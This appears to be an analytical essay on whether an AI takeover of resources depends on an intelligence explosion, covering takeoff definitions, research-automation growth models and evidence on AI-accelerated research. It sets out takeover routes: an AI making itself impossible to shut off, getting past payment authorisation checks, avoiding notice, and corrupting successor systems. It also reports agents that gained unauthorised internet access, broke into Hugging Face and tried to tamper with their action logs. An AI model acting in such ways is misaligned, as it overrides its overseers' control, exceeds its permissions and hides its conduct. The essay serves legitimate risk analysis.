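# Does an AI takeover of resources require a rapid intelligence explosion?

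## What a takeover of resources means, and how its speed is measured

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems, instead of people, control most of the world's money, machines, land and energy. Many researchers who worry about a takeover expect it to follow an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress at the earlier pace take months or less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which a self-improving system becomes superhuman in every field within weeks, then secures irreversible control over critical resources "in hours", while officials are still working out what has happened.

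Many people doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming, and some find that reassuring. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the explosion the "foundational premise" of the case for existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) and argues that sixty years have produced no empirical support for it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposed opinions on AI risk, reports a similar argument from two speakers. They argue that self-improving AI needs specialised computing infrastructure that takes years to build, so takeoff cannot be fast and society has time to observe, debate and respond.

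If an AI takeover requires an intelligence explosion, every bottleneck in AI research is evidence of safety. But if gradual growth would be enough, the same bottlenecks may do little more than delay a takeover. The claim that a takeover requires an explosion therefore needs its own defence, and we must define "takeover" and "fast" before we can assess it.

### What it means to take resources

People who talk about "controlling the world's resources" often conflate four conditions: producing most of the output, owning most of the assets, directing how those assets are used, and being impossible to dislodge. Some of these can quite easily hold without the others.

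Suppose the trustees of a large pension fund hand its management to an AI. The AI trades the fund's holdings and votes its shares, which gives it a say in choosing the boards of several hundred companies. It produces almost nothing itself and legally owns none of the assets, but it directs an enormous pool of capital. Whether it has taken anything over depends on whether the trustees can dismiss it. If they can promptly replace it with a human manager, they have lost nothing.

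A fund's owners might be unable to stop an AI that manages its assets, even if they still have the password. In a comment on *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter guide from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a reader imagined a stock-trading AI with no great general intelligence. It arranges its investments so that stopping it would bring disaster on many powerful financial institutions, while leaving it running keeps paying them. The fund's legal title to its assets is then worth very little, because enforcing it would set off the disaster.

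Economic output without security is also a weak position, because factories stand on territory that usually belongs to someone with an army. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thought an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

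So the conditions that matter most are direction and security. A resource takeover is AI systems gaining effective control of most productive resources, against or without human wishes. Effective control means direction that people cannot take back. The pension fund alone does not qualify as a takeover because it does not hold most productive resources. It does illustrate loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that make the decisive choices. The fund's trustees have lost control of their manager even if the rest of the economy carries on as before.

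The definition does not require violence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, who uses "defeat" for the more extreme case of AI that could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. A resource takeover might end that way, but it would also count if people lived comfortably and no longer had any say over the factories.

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, this depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. Grace's readers disagreed about whether the United States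 could have dominated the world during its brief monopoly on atomic bombs. One thought it could have, had it been willing to attack Soviet cities. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. No one can settle that counterfactual, but it shows that the power to do terrible damage can fall far short of the power to rule. An AI that wrecked civilisation and itself would have caused a catastrophe without taking over any resources.

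It also matters who ends up in charge. If a company or state uses obedient AI to gain control of most of the world's industry, that is a monopoly or a conquest carried out with AI. The result could be dreadful, but people still make the decisive choices, and other people can bargain with them, sue them or overthrow them. An AI takeover in the strict sense requires misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The distinction can blur when a company legally owns the resources but its AI systems direct all their use. As in the pension-fund example, the question is then whether the board could still remove those systems from control.

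### Three ways to time a takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Human-level AI can do the work people do at competitive cost. For timing takeoff, the relevant work is intellectual, and software may well reach that level before robots do. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or less, and gradual if it takes years or decades. But forecasters have used different events to mark its start and end. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the usage, opens with the complaint that people who argue for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often turn out to mean something unexpected by it.

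Bostrom measures takeoff speed as the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence vastly greater than the combined intellectual resources of present-day humanity. His cut-offs are more extreme than the ones above: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He measures only what the machine can do, so a system could complete the whole takeoff inside a single building.

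In 2018, Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by world economic output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses "no takeoff" for the view that a one-year doubling will never come. The test concerns how gradually growth accelerates, and in the past it has mostly accelerated gradually enough to count as slow. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory for cases where output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. It found two, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one in the millennia before that, around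 the beginnings of agriculture.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, measures speed by how many years of technological progress each calendar year would bring if AI automated all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. A year of progress here means the average yearly improvement they have made in batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and other physical technology over the past two decades. Someone who expects AI to be just another useful tool might answer one or two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years, or roughly twenty or thirty years of progress per calendar year. In a podcast interview, Cotra said there was a good chance that by 2050 the world will have seen the equivalent of 10,000 years of progress.

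These measures can disagree about the same future. Suppose AI reaches human level on January 1 and strong superintelligence three days later, all through software. Its designs for better chips and machines still have to wait for construction, regulatory approval and backlogged toolmakers. World output doubles over the next four years and only later doubles in a single year, while physical technology advances five years per calendar year. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure and slow by Christiano's. By Cotra's, the change is brisk but far short of centuries of progress in a season. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. Impact takeoff depends much more on bottlenecks and on people's decisions about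 where to deploy AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, expects the gap to be enormous. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he predicted that world output would stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He thought regulation and caution would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, and then an AI strong enough to ignore both would arrive. If he is right, someone watching the output figures for a four-year doubling would get no warning, because growth would stay at a few per cent a year until humanity was wiped out.

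None of the three measures tracks who directs the new output, which is what a takeover is about. Tobias Baumann's suggestion, also in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, is to track how quickly the share of world economic activity attributable to autonomous AI systems rises. This comes closer, but it still measures output, so the pension-fund manager would barely affect it.

### How the dispute developed

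The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, before any machine existed that could have started one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines", which would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument does not include a rate of improvement or an account of how the machine would acquire physical resources such as factories.

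Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated those gaps on a shared blog in 2008 and later published the debate as a book. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so quickly that it outstripped the world's ability to control it. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work and no single project pulling far ahead. His model of an economy running on emulated human brains has world output doubling every few months, although many people describe his view as a slow one. He rejected the idea that one project would collect the gains. The dispute was at least as much about concentration as about speed, and people have conflated the two ever since.

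Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to frame the disagreement in terms of returns, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Poor returns give a "fizzle". Returns just good enough to sustain growth give "combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and people have some chance to react. High returns on short timescales give the explosion. He also sketched how the explosion might reach the physical world. The AI first rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, so it need not wait for new chip factories. Once it can design proteins to order, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some with a seventy-two-hour turnaround, and uses the products to build its own molecular factories. Much of the takeover happens in that last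 step, which depends on claims about biochemistry and manufacturing that the returns to intelligence do not settle.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and supplied much of the vocabulary. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but did not rule out a slow one. Christiano replied in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He therefore expected the world to have been changing rapidly for years by the time superintelligence arrives.

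Yudkowsky's best counterexample was the chimpanzee. Chimps have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact, so a small addition to a mind can evidently make a vast difference to what it can do. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimps for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies will select their systems for usefulness at every stage and will not miss an easy improvement of that size. That seems right, but it only weakens the analogy and doesn't show that no such jump exists. Christiano apparently agrees, since *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the exchange, reports that he gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

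The term "slow takeoff" has misled some people into thinking that governments would have plenty of time to deliberate. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every twenty-five years. In Christiano's slow takeoff, output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Two decades of growth at 19% would make the economy thirty-two times its original size, while at today's pace it would not even double. Even before the one-year doubling, Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in recorded history.

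By 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* could cite AI that was already helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Forecasters still disagree about advanced AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement. The rest persists among people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

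### Necessary, sufficient, or only more likely

"Takeover depends on an intelligence explosion" can mean that an explosion is necessary for a takeover, that it is sufficient for one, or that it makes one more likely. People switch between these meanings, and different evidence bears on each.

The reassuring argument needs necessity. Let E be an explosion and T a takeover. Then

P(T) = P(E) × P(T given E) + P(no E) × P(T given no E).

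If a takeover requires an intelligence explosion, the chance of a takeover without one is zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover given an explosion is 40%, and that new evidence cuts the chance of an explosion from 50% to 10%. If an explosion is necessary, the risk of a takeover falls from 20% to 4%. If there is also a 20% chance of a takeover without an explosion, the total risk falls only from 30% to 22%, a reduction of about a quarter. To justify the larger reduction, a sceptic also has to show that a takeover would fail without an explosion, and a chart of diminishing returns to AI research does not show that.

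There is a respectable case for the narrower claim that a single project would need a rapid intelligence explosion to take over resources. In his 2014 comments, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes. This leaves open what happens if AI systems belonging to thousands of different owners end up directing most resources. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a line of work which holds that the case for catastrophic risk is better set out as many separate paths, and that readers mistake it for a single story in which every step must come true.

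The most alarming accounts rely on the claim that an intelligence explosion would be enough for a takeover. Yudkowsky argues that strategies of reacting to AIs and restraining them will probably fail in the long run, but he says only that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI "can end up mostly determining" the outcome. He also says that a sudden takeoff is neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good, because much depends on the goals of the AI that undergoes it. An explosion that produced a superintelligence willing to follow instructions would not be a takeover in the strict sense, whatever its other effects.

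The remaining, more modest claim is that an explosion makes a takeover more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that if people start a full-throttle process of AIs designing AIs, losing control is "highly likely and the default". It also says that control can be lost structurally, as society hands decisions to automated systems it can no longer do without. Evidence against an explosion would therefore reassure someone who accepts both claims, but would not remove their concern.

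How much worry remains depends on the other routes, and every route, fast or slow, has to complete the same four steps. First, the AI must be able to do something that commands resources, which might be brilliant research or might be ordinary office work at a tenth of the price. Second, it needs some initial resources to work with, such as chips, money, machines or delegated authority. Third, its holdings must grow faster than everyone else's. Fourth, it must keep its position when people notice and try to take it back. An intelligence explosion suddenly supplies the capability and might make the remaining steps much easier, but it does not by definition include them. The pension-fund manager starts with the second step already complete, because the trustees signed the resources over to it.

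## How automated AI research could produce a sudden lead

A leading AI company employs a few thousand researchers and has enough chips to run millions of copies of its best model. If those copies became as good at AI research as the human researchers, the company's research workforce would grow a thousandfold. The copies would look for ways to make AI software more capable and reduce the computing power it needs. The same chips could then run more copies, or more capable ones, which would find further improvements. An intelligence explosion produced by this loop alone, without new chips, is called a software intelligence explosion.

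In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how large the first automated research staff might be. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculated that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A model working on a research problem for up to eight hours writes about half a million tokens, so OpenAI could run roughly twenty million automated researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

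The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computation to run than today's models, which may not be true at first. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people. Better software would reduce the computation needed, so the high initial requirement would probably delay the feedback loop rather than stop it.

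### The growth equation

Forethought's toy model shows how the loop can speed up or die out. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only three papers instead, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster still if the number of papers required keeps growing at that rate.

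Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The outcome depends on whether doubling the workforce more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

The general version comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, and let E be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they make progress less than twice as fast because they partly duplicate one another's work.

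Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labour is proportional to software efficiency, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential.

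With no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling time of three months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14 months | 74 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 2 weeks | 14 months |

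Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2 they take 19 months instead of 30, a fairly mild acceleration in which the pace only triples. Much of the suddenness may come from automation itself. Forethought guesses that software efficiency doubles about every six months with human researchers, and that switching fully to AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. The value of r then determines whether progress keeps speeding up or gradually slows.

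Automated research could still be dangerous if r were below 1. Forethought calculates that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, AI software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Progress would eventually slow, but it would start from systems that could already do everything an AI researcher does.

### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software efficiency has grown in a field with how fast human research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled twice while cumulative effort doubled once, r was 2.

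Forethought relies on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which gives a central estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Chan and colleagues use later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last rules out a slowdown.

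Chan and colleagues average these estimates and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. If AI research were fully automated and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace after about 17 months. The calculation uses λ = 1.40, which is unusual because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Standard versions of the model, including the one in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cap λ at 1 because researchers get in one another's way. With the same r and λ capped at 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is six months longer but still very fast.

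The historical data also have biases in both directions. AI companies were buying far more chips during the years the data cover, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly reduces the computing power needed for large training runs but has a fairly small effect on small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the record suggests. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further tuning and better tools, which makes them too low. They also measure the computing power needed to *train* a model to a given standard, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing power needed to *run* it. And they often measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers, which depends heavily on where one draws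 the borders of a field.

The two reports do not independently confirm each other. The later paper uses the same kind of model as the Forethought report, and its 22 authors include Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to modelling AI research progress with a single parameter, r. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already mastered. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, a huge, cheap AI workforce has to wait for people to finish the tasks it cannot do.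 If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw from these uncertainties. Most of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the current rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The explosion rate is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

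Roughly even odds is a reasonable summary of this evidence, but Tadepalli's model has a large limitation. It includes only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the chips those researchers need for their experiments.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI research is largely experimental. Someone has an idea for a better training method, trains a model with it and sees whether the model improves. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million new researchers would soon have far more ideas than they could test.

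How much this matters depends on how easily a company can replace experiments with thought. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce chips, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments more carefully or learn as much from smaller ones. If it is below 1, extra labour can increase effective research effort only up to a limit. Suppose σ is 0.5, labour and experiments matter equally, and a lab starts with one unit of each. Even an infinite supply of researchers would only double the lab's effective research effort.

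*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It examines how computing power per employee changed as salaries rose relative to the price of computing. The first model treats all research computing alike and gives σ = 2.58, which implies that labour and computing are good substitutes. The second model counts experiments near the size of the largest current models and gives σ = −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

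Both results come from the same 27 observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing can replace people. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than salaries. The companies kept paying for those experiments, as one would expect if nothing could replace them.

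If the first model is right, an explosion requires only the usual condition, r above 1. If the second is right, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually have set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. Better algorithms alone do not solve the problem, because they reduce the compute that experiments need and make the largest models more powerful in the same proportion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that people can already extrapolate from very small training runs, but add that such runs may reveal little about what works at the frontier.

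The data are not good enough to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption weakens the test of the second model most, because it holds the number of possible frontier experiments nearly constant. The first model also has a problem: if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have made little difference, but it reversed the result. A compute bottleneck is therefore a good reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion, but nobody has shown that it would prevent one.

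### Retraining, leftover tasks and new chips

A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from many of its discoveries, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. The growth equation does not include this delay.

When r is above 1, efficiency in the standard equation becomes infinite on a definite date, which no one working on these models seems to expect in reality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that such growth requires the generation time, meaning the time needed to go once around the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes a fixed three months, progress can still be faster than exponential, because each generation may bring a larger gain than the last. Long training runs would therefore rule out the most extreme curves but still allow years of progress within months.

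A company can also shorten the wait by improving an existing model with further tuning and better tools, or by training more efficiently so that a shorter run reaches the same standard. Forethought considers these workarounds plausible. Chan and colleagues agree that they exist but know of no direct evidence about how much they can help.

Some research tasks may also resist automation. If a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, infinitely fast AI on the other nine tenths would make research at most ten times as fast. That limit rises if the share done at human speed keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough can in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also note that no one has good data on which tasks will remain unautomated.

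In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines the results of many tests into one score. Since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), a one-point gain has raised research productivity by about 9%. The feedback loop therefore appears too weak to sustain itself so far, though there are signs that it is getting stronger.

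They add that AI might become extremely good at improving AI, because that work offers quick and clear feedback, without improving nearly as much at everything else. This matters for takeover because a system can set records for training efficiency and still be a poor negotiator or a mediocre biologist.

If the software loop is too weak, wider loops might supply what it lacks. An intelligence explosion can take three forms:

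- A software intelligence explosion uses only better algorithms. A new idea can go into use almost immediately, but the stock of chips is fixed.
- A wider explosion also includes chip technology. AI designs better chips, and each new chip that comes out of a factory does more work. AI already helps with chip design, but manufacturers need time to put a design into production.
- The widest form includes chip production as well. AI and robots build the factories, the machines inside them and the power supply, so the number of chips grows along with their quality.

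Each wider loop is slower but less likely to stall. A software explosion might stop for lack of experiments. More and better chips ease that shortage, but making them depends on manufacturing and construction that now take years. An explosion through chip production is already partly an expansion of physical industry, so its speed depends on how quickly machines can build more machines.

### How much of the research AI does now

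OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents at the company completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It also reports that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share completed rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

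Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead tracks how much of the company's research and development AI carries out itself. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of this work in March 2026 with people giving it no more than broad oversight, and by August the figure had reached 26%.

These increases are large, but the share of tasks that agents do is a poor measure of how much they speed up research. Even if OpenAI's 46% applied to all of its research and the agents did their part instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, and research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the remaining tasks were difficult ones that hold up everything else. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that high-level planning made up only a small part of what OpenAI's agents did. It also reports a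 record number of experiments per researcher in August, but researchers had much more computing power available then, so the agents were not the only cause.

Estimates of effort have a similar weakness. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding project, and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 included work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built something else.

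For a more direct measure, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how fast the company's models were improving. It concluded that they were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year.

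Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The lower figure for the whole industry is also hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations that METR considered: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

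Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. Anthropic has told investors that it may be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. A one-time doubling of a lab's speed would be a large gain, but it would not make the lab's feedback loop more explosive. The METR result is evidence that AI now speeds up research substantially, but only weak evidence that r is above 1.

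Pretraining loss, another measure of progress, tracks how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI published its own. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. The measure does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so it would not reflect any gains in research ability from that stage. It also cannot show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, because no lab has yet tried to keep up the pace with a fixed stock.

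### From knowledge to control

Faster research can widen the gap between companies even when the follower is no further behind in time. Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is eight times as efficient. The leader may not keep that advantage, since rivals may copy, buy or steal what it has learned.

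At first, the advantage also belongs to the company, not its AI. Automated research could change this in a way that ordinary technical progress would not, because AI systems that do most of the research help decide how their successors turn out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later system. People who no longer do the research would have fewer chances to notice and, over time, less of the expertise they would need.

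Automated AI research produces knowledge, such as better algorithms, better plans and perhaps designs for remarkable machines. It does not produce the factories to build those machines or permission to use the land. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* lists three conditions for a sudden catastrophe after a superintelligent AI arrives. The AI must already know enough to carry out its plan or learn the rest quickly, it must quickly turn that knowledge into control over something that matters, and it must be inclined to misuse that control right away. "Quickly" here means minutes to a couple of weeks, and a single step that takes months to years makes the whole sequence slow.

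An AI can take over resources quickly when a powerful system already exists and only a narrow barrier, such as a password or an official's approval, keeps the AI from using it. For example, a bank's payment system can already move billions of dollars, and an AI that got past its authorisation checks could move that money without inventing anything.

An AI can also work quickly when its target is entirely digital. To find a flaw in a computer system, it can try thousands of approaches in an afternoon and learn immediately whether each one works. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test. The agents set up a makeshift message board, coordinated their work, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They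 also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The agents were far from superintelligent, and they took information rather than industrial assets. But computing power is a productive resource, and a more capable system could use similar methods to seize some of it.

Plans that depend on new physical technology are much slower, because someone has to make and test each new material or drug. In the paper's simulation, an AI works through a list of possible discoveries. An AI that always chooses the best available idea finishes in 9.4 units of time with quick digital tests, but needs 902 with physical tests that take a hundred times as long. Compulsory approvals slow a highly capable AI disproportionately, because it wastes little time otherwise. In the digital version, requiring approval for some steps cuts its advantage over an ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

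The simulation's conclusion follows partly from its assumptions. Intelligence affects only which idea is tested next, and the length of a test is fixed. A capable research team could run many tests in parallel, replace some with calculations, or design faster ones. Some delay would remain however intelligent the team was, because cells take time to grow and concrete takes time to set.

If security were poor, an AI could seize money, software and computing power within days of a jump in capability. It could not take over most of the world's farms, mines, power stations and factories that fast unless people had already put AI in charge of them. But this limit only delays a takeover, because an AI that can avoid notice for a year, or that has become too useful to switch off, does not need to finish quickly.

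## How fast automated industry could grow without smarter AI

Suppose AI reaches human level at every kind of work, including physical work, and then stops improving, and nobody invents a better robot, chip or power station. Physical production could still grow many times faster than it does today, because machines could build new factories and the robots to run them. An industrial explosion is rapid growth of this kind, in which machines build more machines without human labour. If one is possible, it could put enormous new resources within AI's reach without an intelligence explosion.

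### Why labour limits growth

A bakery that doubles its ovens, flour and bakers can double its bread, because it can run a second copy of what it already does. The growth models in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, apply the same principle to whole economies. But a bakery that buys more ovens and can't hire more bakers gains very little. Most economies are in roughly that position, because they can build an oven in days but need about twenty years to raise and train a baker.

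So investors have little reason to build factories much faster than the workforce grows. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

Robots and computer chips would remove the limit, because factories can make more of them and expand without waiting for new workers to grow up. Binder, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out that a humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car, and he assumes it would cost $30,000 in mass production. If it worked around the clock and replaced labour worth $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and repay its cost in six weeks.

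### The growth rate of a one-good economy

The simplest version of such an economy makes only one good, machines, and uses them to make more machines. Three numbers determine how fast it can grow:

- a is the share of output that production itself uses up. In a real economy this would be materials, parts and electricity.
- k is the stock of machines needed to produce one unit of output a year.
- δ is the share of the machines that wears out each year.

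A stock of K machines produces K/k a year. Production uses up the share a, which leaves (1 − a)K/k. Replacing worn-out machines takes δK, and everything left over adds to the stock:

dK/dt = (1 − a)K/k − δK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = (1 − a)/k − δ

If production uses up half of its output, the other half can go into new machines. If each unit of yearly output needs 0.8 units of machines and 6% of the machines wear out each year, the growth rate is g = 0.5/0.8 − 0.06 = 0.565, or about 56% a year. New machines start producing as soon as they exist, so growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in about 1.2 years.

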